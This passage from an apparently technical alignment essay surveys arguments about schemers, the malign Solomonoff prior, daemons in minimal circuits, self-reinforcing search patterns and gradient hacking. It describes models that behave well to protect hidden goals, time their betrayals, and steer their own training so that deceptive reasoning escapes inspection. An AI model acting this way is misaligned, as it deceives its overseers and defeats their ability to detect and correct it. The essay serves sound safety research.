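The parallel with overfitting thus defeats a strict argument that counts functions, but not one that counts programs or weight settings. It weakens the hazy argument by showing how badly such intuitions can fail. Yet the evidence that networks don't usually overfit comes from testing them on new examples, and a schemer would pass those tests. The case against a goal slot weakens Hubinger's version more, one simplified form of which assumes that models share knowledge and a planner and differ only in their goals.

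Neither side can measure how many weight settings produce a schemer. In reply to the essay, Carlsmith said that if gradient descent's biases do make schemers less likely, this is worth arguing for directly. Belrose and Pope sketch two reasons to think they do. The first is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would be bad at long chains of reasoning. The second is that networks tend to learn functions that change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer must react sharply to subtle cues. The first reason is weaker for models that can write out a long chain of reasoning as text.

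### Bad networks close to good ones

Perhaps networks generalise only because bad solutions are rare or far from where training starts. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019), from Tom Goldstein's group, tested this by searching for bad solutions. The researchers trained networks to classify the training examples correctly and a second set of examples incorrectly. These *poisoned* networks fit the training data perfectly but gave wrong answers on new examples.

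On a toy task with two interlocking spirals of points, the researchers started this search from many stages of an ordinary training run and found a bad solution near every one. According to Belrose and Pope, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new points, while the bad networks nearby stayed below 53%, hardly better than guessing. On photographs of house numbers, with ten possible digits, a normal network reached 97.1% and a poisoned one 28.2%. The poisoned network's accuracy is very poor but well above chance, so the claim that poisoned networks do no better than guessing holds only for the toy task.

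The researchers attribute the difference to volume. Small changes to a good network's weights rarely spoil its fit, so it sits in a wide basin of similar solutions. A bad network's boundary between classes twists closely around individual training points, so small changes to the weights spoil its fit. In the house-number task, the basins around good solutions had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than those around bad ones. A small difference in width is enough to produce this ratio. In a network with 270,000 weights, a basin 9% wider in every direction has about $1.09^{270{,}000}$, or $10^{10{,}000}$, times the volume.

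This bias favours wide basins, which are not always what people want. When the researchers placed two rings of points so close together that the natural circular boundary barely fit between them, the networks learned strange curves that cut off some of the points.

### Comparing gradient descent with random draws

If volume explains why networks generalise, choosing weights at random and keeping only those that fit the data should give similar results to gradient descent. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two. For each function $f$ that fits a training set $S$, they estimated the probability that random weights would produce it, given that they fit:

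$$P_B(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{\sum_{g\text{ fits }S}P(g)}.$$

Here $P(f)$ is the share of random weight settings that compute $f$, so this is the filter formula with survival probability one for functions that fit and zero for the rest. They then trained networks many times from random starting weights and counted how often stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reached each function.

In the main experiment, networks learned from 10,000 handwritten digits to tell odd from even, and the researchers treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 test images. There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible sets of answers. In a million samples each from gradient descent and random draws, the same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the results. The average error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for random draws. The 913 functions that both methods found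 made up 97.7% of the gradient descent results and 99.96% of the random draws.

The agreement is not exact, and Mingard and colleagues say that batch size and the choice of optimiser cause smaller differences. For the common functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, which is close compared with a range of 30 orders of magnitude. But two aims that are equally likely under random draws could still differ tenfold under gradient descent, which would give one of them a 91% chance. The random draws were also approximated using the mathematics of infinitely wide networks, because nobody could draw real weights at random until they fit 10,000 images.

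In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues set all of a network's weights, over 10,000 of them, at random, checked whether it classified every training example correctly, and tried again if it didn't. With two classes of image and 2 to 32 training examples, this guess-and-check method generalised about as well as gradient descent. It was practical for only a few examples because, if each guess labels images like a coin toss, fitting 32 of them takes about $2^{32}$ tries, or four billion.

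Chiang and colleagues' result depends on comparing networks with the same training loss, after rescaling their weights. Without this matching, gradient descent does much better, because guess-and-check mostly finds solutions with a higher loss. For larger training sets, they used other methods, which make small random or single-weight changes and keep the improvements. These also generalised about as well as gradient descent, but they build on earlier results, so they don't test whether volume alone is enough.

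Later theoretical results are mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified setting in which a model multiplies several matrices together. It proves that guess-and-check generalises worse as the matrices get wider, and that gradient descent can beat it. But guess-and-check improves with more layers.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a more general result in its favour. A large network can imitate a small one in a huge number of ways, because many of its weights can vary without much effect on the output. Suppose a network of width $w$ and depth $d$ matches the true rule, and someone picks at random a larger network, of width $W$ and depth $D$, that fits $n$ examples. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which it goes wrong is at most about

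$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. For a network of width 1,000 and depth 10, and a true rule that fits in width 10 and depth 3, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has about 10 million weights.

A version of the theorem allows for wrong labels, which the chosen network also has to fit. But if a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the error bound can be as large as that share times $W$. At a width of 1,000, one wrong label in a thousand makes the guarantee useless. The result also applies only if a small network can explain the data, and it doesn't determine which of two equally small explanations, such as seeking doors and seeking red things, the chosen network will use.

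This work supports counting weight settings rather than functions, at least for small networks that learn to classify from random starting weights. No one has made the comparison for a language model in reinforcement learning, where the starting weights come from pretraining.

### Turner's view of what reward does

Alex Turner rejects the picture of training as a choice among finished models. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to a rewarded action, and that the resulting agent need not want reward. The basic policy-gradient update, used in reinforcement learning, shows why:

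$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,(r-V)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a).$$

When a model takes an action and receives a reward above its average, the update changes its weights to make that action more likely. The reward affects the update only by setting its size and direction. The update doesn't compare the network with another that might have scored better, and actions the model hasn't tried have no direct influence.

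One can't infer a model's aim by asking which aim would earn the most reward. An agent that would score highest by seizing control of its own reward won't learn to do so if it never tries. It might even avoid trying if it understands that the reward would change its present aims.

This argument is a reason not to assume that models want reward, but it doesn't prove that they don't. Some systems search explicitly for actions with high predicted reward. In OpenAI's o3, the tendency to follow a grader's preferences grew during reinforcement learning, so step-by-step reinforcement can apparently strengthen something close to a drive for reward.

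If Turner is right, "selection" can still describe what happens inside a single model, where training strengthens some patterns at the expense of others. It can also describe the results of many training runs. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, gradient descent arrived at functions about as often as a filter on random networks would have kept them, although no run compared two finished networks. In that case, treating training as selection predicts the outcome without describing the process, and the prediction is only as reliable as the match between those frequencies.

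### When the route matters

The match can fail if training is *path dependent*, meaning that its result depends on where it starts and what it learns first. A tiny model of the maze shows how. Suppose the model scores each object by adding $a$ if it is a door and $b$ if it is red. Every training door is red, and training minimises $(a+b-1)^2$, which is zero whenever $a+b=1$. Gradient descent always changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, so their difference stays fixed. If they start at 0.1 and 0.5, they end at 0.3 and 0.7, and the model scores a red object that isn't a door above a blue door. If the starting values are swapped, the blue door scores higher.

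The strength of a signal also affects what the model learns. Suppose redness is twice as easy to detect, so that attraction is $a+2b$, and both weights start at zero. Then $b$ grows twice as fast as $a$, and training ends with $a=0.2$ and $b=0.4$. Redness now supplies 0.8 of the attraction to a red door and doorness only 0.2, so the model mainly seeks red, even though training involved no comparison of the two aims.

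Real training shows some of this dependence. In AISI's replication, changing only the random seed considerably changed a model's rate of misbehaviour. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, documents given to the model before reinforcement learning changed which ethical views accompanied cheating, although the reward was the same. The stopping point can also matter. Carlsmith notes that some networks generalise badly when they first reach zero training error, but much better after further training.

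Path dependence also affects the case for scheming. Carlsmith points out that if the path training took didn't affect the outcome, and training strongly favoured simple goals, it should produce schemers with the simplest possible long-term goal. That goal might be to maximise hydrogen, even if training focused on gold coins. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe and expects a schemer's goal to have some connection with its training.

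The same assumption would undermine the motive for scheming. A schemer behaves well in order to keep its goal, but good behaviour wouldn't protect that goal if training kept replacing it with simpler ones. The simplicity argument is strongest when the path training takes has little effect on the result, but scheming works only if a goal that forms early can survive the rest of training.

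## Hostile predictors in idealised induction and in smallest circuits

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is an idealised method of prediction. It considers every possible computer program at once and gives shorter programs more weight, so no training path can affect the result. No computer can carry it out exactly, but theorists use it to study what an unlimited search for good predictors would find. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that it would find hostile predictors. He argued that some of the programs with a perfect record would contain reasoning beings who predict well only until they can gain something from a false prediction.

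### How Solomonoff induction weighs programs

Suppose the data so far are a string $x$ of zeros and ones. Every program whose output begins with $x$ stays in the calculation with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits. (This is the chance of writing the program by tossing a coin for each bit.) All other programs drop out. If $M(x)$ is the total weight of the programs that remain, the probability that the next bit is 1 is

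$$\frac{M(x1)}{M(x0)+M(x1)},$$

where $x1$ means $x$ followed by a 1.

Say the data are 0101 and only three programs fit, with these invented lengths:

| What the program prints | Length | Weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 repeated forever | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 |
| 0101, then only ones | 11 bits | 1/2,048 | 1 |
| 0101, then 10 repeated forever | 13 bits | 1/8,192 | 1 |

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the 11-bit program has half the weight of the 10-bit one. The weights are in the ratio 8 to 4 to 1, so the probability of a 0 is 8/13, or 62%. If a 0 comes next, only the 10-bit program survives. The filter formula applies exactly, with $2^{-\ell}$ as the prior and a survival probability of one or zero.

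Solomonoff induction has a strong guarantee on its total loss, where a predictor that gave probability $q$ to the bit that came up loses $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that a weighted mixture of predictors never loses much more in total than any one of its members. If a good predictor can be written in 1,000 bits, Solomonoff induction loses at most about 1,000 bits more than that predictor, however long the data. But the guarantee doesn't limit when the losses happen. A predictor loses about 10 bits when it gives a one in a thousand chance to what really happens, so Solomonoff induction could make about a hundred such mistakes within the extra 1,000 bits, and they could all fall on the predictions that matter most.

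No computer can match Solomonoff induction. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a program that always outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns a lower probability. Solomonoff induction would eventually learn that sequence, but the predictor never would. Its weights also depend on the programming language. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a fixed number of extra bits, but Sterkenburg points out that for a given set of data, the choice of language can change the probabilities by any factor.

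### The argument that the prior is malign

Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, expanded Christiano's argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Short programs can simulate whole worlds, and a long running time doesn't count against them. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, takes between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the language.
2. Some of these worlds run long enough to produce inhabitants who reason and plan, and who come to control much of their world.
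3. A program also needs a rule for turning its world into output, such as reading one cell at regular intervals. Inhabitants who understand their own physics can work out which rules are simplest and take control of those places.
4. *This step needs intent.* Some inhabitants want to influence other worlds, including one where people use Solomonoff induction to make an important decision. They work out what data those people will have and reproduce it in their own output. They plan to send a prediction that serves their own ends when the decision comes.
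5. *This step needs selection.* The data eliminate every program whose output doesn't match. The inhabitants' program survives, and if it is shorter than the honest programs that also match, it has most of the weight.
6. When the people ask for the prediction that matters, they get the one the inhabitants chose.

Xu uses an analogy to explain how the shortest way to predict our world could involve simulating a different one. Imagine a version of the programming language Python in which programmers must type every letter of a command ten times. Python has a command, "exec", that runs ordinary text as code. The shortest way to write almost any long program in the new language is therefore to type "exec" with its letters repeated and put a normal Python program after it. If the new language had safety features that Python lacks, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass them.

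The detour saves bits if the inhabitants' program has less to specify than the honest one. An honest program must describe the laws and starting conditions of our world, and then pick out the camera or keyboard that the data come from. The inhabitants' program must describe their world and an output rule, but the inhabitants work out the rest by reasoning. They can ignore places where nobody uses Solomonoff induction for anything important, and users whose programming language makes the inhabitants' own world hard to describe. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion worlds use a suitable language, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases multiplies the weight behind each by $10^9$ to $10^{12}$, which saves 30 to 40 bits.

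These are guesses, and the result is extremely sensitive to them. If the inhabitants' program and the honest one differ in length by 40 bits, the shorter one has about a trillion times as much weight. Nobody knows either length anywhere near that accurately.

### Objections and replies

Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then turn hostile without being longer than one that always predicts correctly. Its inhabitants decide on the betrayal, so the program needs no extra instruction telling it when to turn.

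Groups with different aims might also cancel each other out, but one simple world could outweigh all its rivals on a given decision, because every extra bit halves a program's weight. Even a hundred worlds of equal weight could avoid cancelling each other out if each tried to influence decisions only 1% of the time.

A more serious difficulty is that the inhabitants can't observe their program's output. For every program that writes a 1 when a certain cell is on, an equally short one writes a 0, and the inhabitants can't tell which one is running. Christiano answers that they don't need to know. They can send their message through many places at once, and any program that garbles it will be ruled out because its output won't match the data. An honest program also has a decoding problem, since it may have to read the magnetic pattern on one particular hard drive, which nobody designed to be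 easy to find.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, objects that the inhabitants can influence the ideal method but can't calculate how, because they live inside a computable world and can't simulate anybody who uses an uncomputable method. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but those people want answers quickly. Their approximation would therefore give little weight to slow programs that simulate whole universes, including the one the inhabitants live in, so the inhabitants would have little influence on it.

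A reader replied that influencing a process takes less computation than copying it. For example, an expert who advises a government can guess what will win its trust without copying the government. This is true of governments, but nostalgebraist doubts that it holds for a system that contains itself, where a small error in the approximation might change the whole outcome. The argument depends on the mathematics of this case, which nobody has worked out.

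Cole Wyeth, previously a sceptic of the argument, partly accepted it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Wyeth had reasoned that if Solomonoff induction gives a high probability to being in a simulation, then people should too, and nobody is being tricked. Conversations at a conference, particularly with Sam Eisenstat, changed this view. Solomonoff induction doesn't account for the fact that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts, so its prior treats the data as if they could just as well come from the middle of a star. An honest program therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a reasoner. The hostile program can omit most of those bits, because its inhabitants care only about decision-makers. People already know that their data come from an observer, so they have reason to give the simulation less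 weight than Solomonoff induction does.

Wyeth still guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". The hostile world has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early (since specifying a very late time can take many bits), have enormous computing power and care about events in other worlds. Its inhabitants may also have to coordinate with rivals. Whenever an important moment passes without interference, hypotheses that predicted interference at that moment lose their weight. As a group, however, the hostile hypotheses lose weight slowly, because different simulators could choose different moments.

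### The same argument without Solomonoff induction

David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the argument does not need short programs. In his example, people ask a superintelligent and perfectly honest predictor whether, in ten years, their president will approve of having gone to war with a neighbouring alien civilisation. The predictor reasons that somebody could easily create millions of simulations of this moment, so it is probably in one. Whoever runs the simulations probably wants to influence real predictors. If they favour the aliens, they will show a satisfied president only after a surrender, so the predictor forecasts that the president will be pleased with surrender but not with war.

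Matolcsi mainly blames the question. People asked the predictor only for a probability, but if they care about consequences, they should also weigh each possibility by what depends on it. Suppose there are a million simulated predictors for every real one, and that war would please the real president. The predictor then puts war's chance of approval at about one in a million. But if the real decision has a trillion times as much at stake as each simulated one, it outweighs all the simulations together by a million to one. The predictor may also have more reason than the people asking to think that it is in a simulation, because simulating a predictor alone takes less computation than simulating everyone affected by its advice.

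In this version, Solomonoff induction is just one way to decide how much each of infinitely many possible observers counts. The hostile forecast comes mainly from simulators with intentions and a predictor that takes them into account, and much less from step 5, which removes programs that don't match the data. Matolcsi concedes that probably none of this matters in practice in the near future.

### What limited computation changes

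Real learners can't wait for a program to simulate a universe. A simple way to build this into the prior is to divide each program's weight by its running time $t$, giving

$$2^{-\ell}/t.$$

This is a form of the *speed prior*, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced. It penalises a doubling of a program's running time as much as one extra bit of length. If simulating a hostile world takes $10^{30}$ times as many steps as predicting directly, the simulation's extra penalty is about 100 bits, which would more than cancel a 40-bit advantage.

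An honest simulation of our own universe would lose out in the same way. The remaining programs are efficient shortcuts, and some may learn or plan. The danger would then come from a mesa-optimiser inside the winning program rather than from a civilisation in a simulated world. A reader of Wyeth's essay pointed out that Solomonoff induction with fixed limits on program length and running time keeps a similar guarantee on total error. Another replied that a predictor with goals of its own could still save its errors for when they would serve those goals.

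Penalising computation looked like a remedy because deception takes extra steps, and the penalty counts each one. A prior that rewards only short programs hardly penalises those steps, since a few lines of code can start a very long chain of reasoning.

One informal argument concludes that the speed prior never favours a program that searches for its answers, but it holds only for brute-force search. Trying $2^k$ possibilities takes about $2^k$ steps, which adds $k$ bits to the program's penalty. Writing the answer into the program also adds $k$ bits, so brute force has no advantage. Other methods can be much faster. For a system of linear equations with 1,000 unknowns, each zero or one, trying every combination adds about 1,000 bits, and so does storing the solution. The standard method, eliminating one unknown at a time, takes around a billion steps, which adds 30 bits plus the length of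 a short program. If planning is more like elimination than like brute force, even the speed prior can favour a program that plans.

### Could the smallest circuit contain a hostile reasoner?

Christiano posed a cleaner version of the problem in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018). A circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple logic gates with no loops, so each gate operates once per input. The number of gates therefore measures total computation, and a small circuit can't run for a very long time the way a short program can. Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a task could contain a "daemon", here a reasoner that solves the task only because doing so currently serves its own goals.

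A simple argument suggests that the smallest circuit that predicts well would not be hostile. Suppose a circuit uses 1,000 gates to predict somebody's behaviour and another 50 to work out whether predicting well is in its interest. During testing, the answer is always yes. An engineer could therefore replace the 50 gates with a fixed "yes" and get a smaller circuit that predicts equally well and can never decide to stop. This means the original circuit was not the smallest.

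But the 50 gates may not be separate from the rest of the circuit. The gates that work out whether to cooperate might also help with the prediction, so removing them would ruin it. In the extreme case, Christiano notes, the circuit could be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could turn it into the smaller version. Any proof would have to show that a smaller circuit exists without giving an efficient way to build it, which rules out most of the obvious approaches. It is also hard to define a "daemon" precisely enough to prove anything about it.

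Evan Hubinger gave a conditional answer in 2019, in work that Christiano supervised at OpenAI. It rests on two assumptions. First, for some varied set of tasks, the smallest circuit that performs well enough on average works by learning. It searches for a good policy for the task at hand and then runs it. Each task might be to classify an image, given some training examples. Learning can keep the circuit small because a learning method, unlike a table of answers, doesn't have to grow with every new task. Second, on at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.

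Hubinger then combines the tasks into one, which begins by picking one of the $N$ originals at random. If a circuit $\pi$ scores $V_i(\pi)$ on task $i$, its expected score on the combined task is

$$V(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N V_i(\pi),$$

the same as its average over the set. The smallest circuit that reaches the required average is therefore also the smallest circuit for the combined task. Since it behaves deceptively on one of the originals, the combined task is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

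The assumptions are based on the idea that a small circuit might run a search that doesn't favour small circuits. The quickest way to find a working policy may be to look for a simple one, and simple policies could include hostile reasoners. Rewarding speed would then favour a fast search, which could still return a hostile policy.

One reader noticed that the proof doesn't depend on the meaning of "deceptive" or on the assumption about learning. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has any given property on one of them, then so does the smallest circuit for the combined task. The converse is trivial, because a set can contain just one task. So either both kinds of deceptive circuit exist or neither does, and the theorem doesn't establish which. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general, but said that the story about learning was there to make the assumptions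 plausible.

Another reader doubted that story, arguing that if the smallest circuit has no room for reasoning about deception, it may have no room for a search either, and could contain the finished policy instead. Hubinger replied that for a large enough set of tasks, such as finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, a general method like gradient descent should beat any collection of stored answers. This seems right for some large sets of tasks, which undermines the idea that the smallest circuit never searches. The second assumption, that such a search would find something deceptive, has much less support.

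### Asking a person when the leading models disagree

A learner could avoid relying on any one predictor, instead of trying to keep hostile predictors out of the prior. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a system that learns to act as a human demonstrator would. It keeps many models of the demonstrator and updates their weights each time the demonstrator acts. At each step, it gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of the leading models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks the human to act.

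For example, if one leading model gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the system takes the first action 60% of the time, the second 10% of the time, and asks 30% of the time. Suppose a hostile model has predicted perfectly for years and then becomes certain that the human would transfer all the money abroad, while an honest model is certain that the human wouldn't. The lowest probability given to each action is zero, so the system always asks. One honest model among the leading models is enough to stop the transfer. Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) presents this as a way to limit what mesa-optimisers could achieve.

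A model counts as leading if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the true model of the human starts with weight $w$, it stays among the leading models forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. As long as it does, the system never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the human would. If we include the times it asks the human, an action's total probability is at most $1+\theta$ times what it would be with the human in charge, where $\theta$ is the chance of asking. If $\theta$ were 1% at each of 100 steps, no sequence of events could become more than about 2.7 times as likely as it would be under the human. This bound assumes that the world responds to an action the same way whoever chose it.

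The questions also become rarer. If $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$E\Big[\sum_t\theta_t^3\Big]\le\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

A finite limit on this sum means that the chance of asking must shrink towards zero, though the questions may never stop altogether.

Cohen and colleagues illustrated the method with an imaginary travel agent who chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients. The system had 531,441 models of the agent and set $\alpha$ to $10^{-14}$. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations. Clients would quit if the recommendations clearly failed to match their tastes, but none quit in 20 runs. If all the models start with equal weight, the limit in the formula is about $2\times10^{50}$, so the theorem is almost no use for predicting how many questions the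 system will ask in practice.

The guarantee also requires the true model of the human to be among those the system considers, which is unrealistic if a computer has to run them all. Setting $\alpha$ also requires an estimate of $w$. If hostile models together start with $2^{100}$ times the weight of the honest one, $\alpha$ has to be below about $2^{-100}$ to keep the honest model among those with the most weight. That would leave room for about $10^{30}$ hostile models, each set to betray the user at a different moment and able to force a question. One reader of Cohen's post considered a ratio that large quite possible.

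Letting the human act alone at first can help, because the honest model gains weight whenever other models predict the human's actions badly. But this removes only the models that make mistakes early, so a hostile model that imitates the human perfectly until later loses no weight.

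## Patterns that steer the search that produced them

The hostile programs in Solomonoff induction can't affect how the method treats them, because it weighs every program at once by fixed rules. Practical searches only try options close to the current one, so the current option affects what they try next. A pattern that influences this choice can therefore persist by keeping the search near options that contain it, whether or not it improves the result.

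In one fable about this, a ball rolls down a long slope, and small bumps beside its path push it slightly to one side or the other. When two bumps push in different directions, the ball follows the stronger push and leaves the other bump behind. If bumps that push hard tend to lead to others that push even harder, they eventually become walls. The ball ends up in a winding, nearly level channel, although there is much lower ground outside. Some AI safety researchers call such a self-reinforcing pattern a *demon*. Unlike the "daemons" that Yudkowsky and Christiano described, a demon of this kind doesn't have to reason.

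Life may have begun with chemicals that steered the search that produced them. Chemical systems drift towards lower free energy (energy that can do work) through small random changes, but many reactions first have to cross an energy barrier. Some early chemicals happened to raise or lower these barriers in ways that produced more of themselves. Something similar can happen in a company that tries ideas and keeps the profitable ones. Managers decide which ideas to try, and they may favour those that make them look good, including changes to how the company evaluates managers.

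### How a demon differs from a local optimum

A local optimum is a point that is better than everything near it but not the best overall. One reader of the fable asked how the walled channel differs from an ordinary crater, since both trap the ball. According to the reply, the two can have the same shape, and the difference lies in how the ball got there. A ball falls into the first ordinary crater deep enough to hold it, and nothing compares one crater with another. But in the fable, bumps compete for influence over the ball, and those that steer it best win.

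This competition requires a landscape regular enough that a bump steering the ball now will tend to keep steering it. If the bumps are random and unrelated, winning at one point brings no advantage at the next. Nobody has worked out how much regularity is enough. Path dependence alone is not enough for this competition. In the earlier maze example, the starting weights decided whether the model sought doors or red things, but neither tendency changed the search's route to make itself stronger.

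The fable also suggests that the winning patterns amount to a new optimiser with its own goals. Another reader objected that a feedback loop isn't an optimiser, which seems right. For example, a wall that grows because the ball rolls beside it may trap the ball without searching for anything.

### A landscape of repeating hills

One simulation tested whether demons can form in ordinary gradient descent on a simple function. The loss is

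$$L(x)=-x_0+\epsilon\sum_{j=1}^{16}x_j\,S_j(x).$$

The first term falls as $x_0$ rises, so the search mainly moves toward larger $x_0$. Each $S_j$ is a fixed pattern of hills that is the sum of five random waves and repeats every $2\pi$ in every direction. The factor $x_j$ makes pattern $j$ stronger as the search moves away from zero along that coordinate. The small number $\epsilon$, here 0.0025, keeps the hills faint at first and makes their strength change slowly. There are 16 patterns, so there are 16 coordinates besides $x_0$.

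Suppose pattern 7 has a slanting ridge across the search's path. The ridge turns some of the movement along $x_0$ into sideways movement. If the sideways movement increases $x_7$, the ridge grows and pushes the search further sideways. A ridge that pushes the search along a different coordinate doesn't strengthen itself this way, but it may strengthen another pattern.

The search started with every coordinate at zero and took 5,000 steps of a fixed length, each with a random push of about the same size. For the first 2,500 steps, $x_0$ rose steadily while the other coordinates wandered. Between steps 2,500 and 4,000, a combination of patterns reinforced itself and grew much stronger, though its growth slowed after step 3,500. From about step 4,000, the search was stuck in a valley and $x_0$ stopped rising.

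The search could still have reached much better points by returning the 16 coordinates to zero, which would have removed the hills and let the loss fall forever. Chance alone doesn't easily explain the takeover either. In 2,500 steps, the random pushes would typically move each coordinate by only about 2.4. At that distance, the combined slope of all 16 patterns is about a third as steep as that of the first term. Something had to keep pushing the coordinates outwards, as the feedback would.

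However, feedback doesn't prove that the patterns competed. A reader reran the simulation with just one pattern, and the search still got stuck. The simulation's author tried other random landscapes, found some in which no demon appeared, and took this as a sign that selection mattered. The reader replied that in one of these landscapes the ridges lay straight across the search's path, so they couldn't push it sideways. The search might simply get stuck on the first slanting ridge it meets.

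These runs can't settle the question. A better test would be to run the search many times on the same landscape with different random pushes. If the patterns compete, the same few should win most of the time, whereas if the search catches on the first suitable ridge, the winner should depend more on the pushes. The author also accepts that the model is contrived, since the formula makes each pattern stronger in a particular direction. The model shows that gradient descent can strengthen a pattern that eventually stops its progress, but not how often this happens in neural networks.

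### Competition inside small networks

Patterns compete inside real networks. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to add numbers around a clock face, where 10 o'clock plus 4 hours is 2 o'clock. A network can solve this by arranging the numbers in circles. A clock with 59 hours has 29 possible circles, which differ in which numbers sit next to each other. The random starting weights contain a faint trace of every circle, but usually only three to five survived training.

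Circles with stronger traces at the start were more likely to survive, with a correlation of 0.85 between starting strength and survival rate. A circle made much stronger than the rest before training survived almost every time. Circles that grew faster in the first few steps, or shrank less, were also more likely to survive.

But one surviving circle alone couldn't solve the task, while three together solved it almost perfectly. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a similar mixture of competition and cooperation between strategies in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proves a related result about frequencies, which correspond to Ding and colleagues' circles. If all the frequencies in a neuron start equally strong, the one that starts out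 best aligned will dominate.

The circles helped the network solve its task, and those that survived had a head start in doing so. There is no evidence that any of them survived by steering training away from a better solution, as a demon would.

### Genes that bias their own inheritance

Genetics has a well-documented case of a pattern that spreads by biasing the search. Natural selection favours genes whose carriers reproduce more. If a parent has one copy of a gene variant, each of its offspring normally has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A *segregation distorter* is a stretch of DNA that raises its own chance of being inherited above 50%.

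House mice have a selfish genetic element called the *t* haplotype, a block of linked genes that covers about a third of chromosome 17. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* describes how it works. A male with one copy makes equal numbers of sperm with and without the block. The block acts as a poison that disables the tails of sperm without it and an antidote that protects sperm with it. Four stretches of DNA within the block run in reverse order, which stops the usual shuffling of genes between chromosomes from separating the poison and the antidote.

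*Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population* (Manser, König and Lindholm, 2020) reports that carrier males pass the block to about 90% of their offspring. The poison does not act in carrier females, which pass the block on at the normal rate of 50%. But embryos with two copies of the same variant die. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* (Lindholm, Musolf and colleagues, 2013) found that litters in laboratory crosses were 40% smaller when both parents were carriers.

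These deaths limit how common the block can become. Let $y$ be the share of adults that carry one copy, and suppose that males pass it on 90% of the time and females 50%. If mating is random, a share $0.9y$ of successful sperm and $0.5y$ of eggs have the block. After removing the embryos with two copies, the share of carriers in the next generation is

$$y'=\frac{1.4y-0.9y^2}{1-0.45y^2}.$$

When the block is rare, the number of carriers grows by 40% per generation, even though the block doesn't help the mice. Growth stops when two-thirds of the mice are carriers.

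In a wild population in a Swiss barn, however, Manser and colleagues found the block in only 11.8% of 3,126 newborns. The main reason seems to be that females often mate with several males. In 47% of 682 litters, the pups had more than one father. The block disables about half of a carrier male's sperm, and in earlier laboratory tests, carriers fathered only about 11% of offspring when competing with a normal male.

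A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a share $p$ of females mate with two males and the rest with one. If carriers are rare, a carrier male has $1-p+2(0.113)p$, or $1-0.774p$, times as many offspring as a normal male. The block spreads only if

$$0.9(1-0.774p)+0.5>1,$$

which requires $p$ to be below about 57%. The model that Manser and colleagues used gives 58%. They estimated that the real figure was 61%, because some females that mated with several males still had litters with a single father. The block should therefore slowly disappear from this barn, and it had been declining since the population began in 2002. The estimates are too uncertain to be sure that it will vanish completely.

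The *t* haplotype beats its rival chromosome inside a male in a way that lowers the male's chances against other males. Selection among whole animals can therefore limit the haplotype's spread. Gradient descent acts more directly against a pattern that harms a neural network's performance, because it can change the pattern itself.

### Gradient hacking

Patterns in computer programs have also gained influence by interfering with how a search assigns credit. Douglas Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), describes a program that invented its own rules for making discoveries and rated each rule's worth from 0 to 1,000. One rule quickly reached 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture. Because the rules could change almost any part of the program, Lenat had to put some of the code in a layer they couldn't modify.

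A neural network trained by gradient descent has no list of discoverers to edit, but it could still influence its own training updates, for example by deliberately performing badly in certain circumstances. This idea is called *gradient hacking*. Hubinger's essay *Gradient hacking* considers a deceptively aligned model, which behaves well to protect another aim. The model checks whether its aim has changed and fails badly if it has. Any small change to the aim would then raise the loss, so gradient descent should preserve the aim. The check never has to find a change, so it might add almost nothing to the loss. The model would only need to create a ridge of higher loss that training won't cross, and could leave the best possible solution unchanged.

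Hubinger worried about a case where developers can detect deceptive reasoning but can check for it only once, after training. A model with this information might steer its training until the same bad behaviour became automatic and no longer involved deceptive reasoning, so the check would find none. To prevent this, Hubinger proposed inspecting models throughout training.

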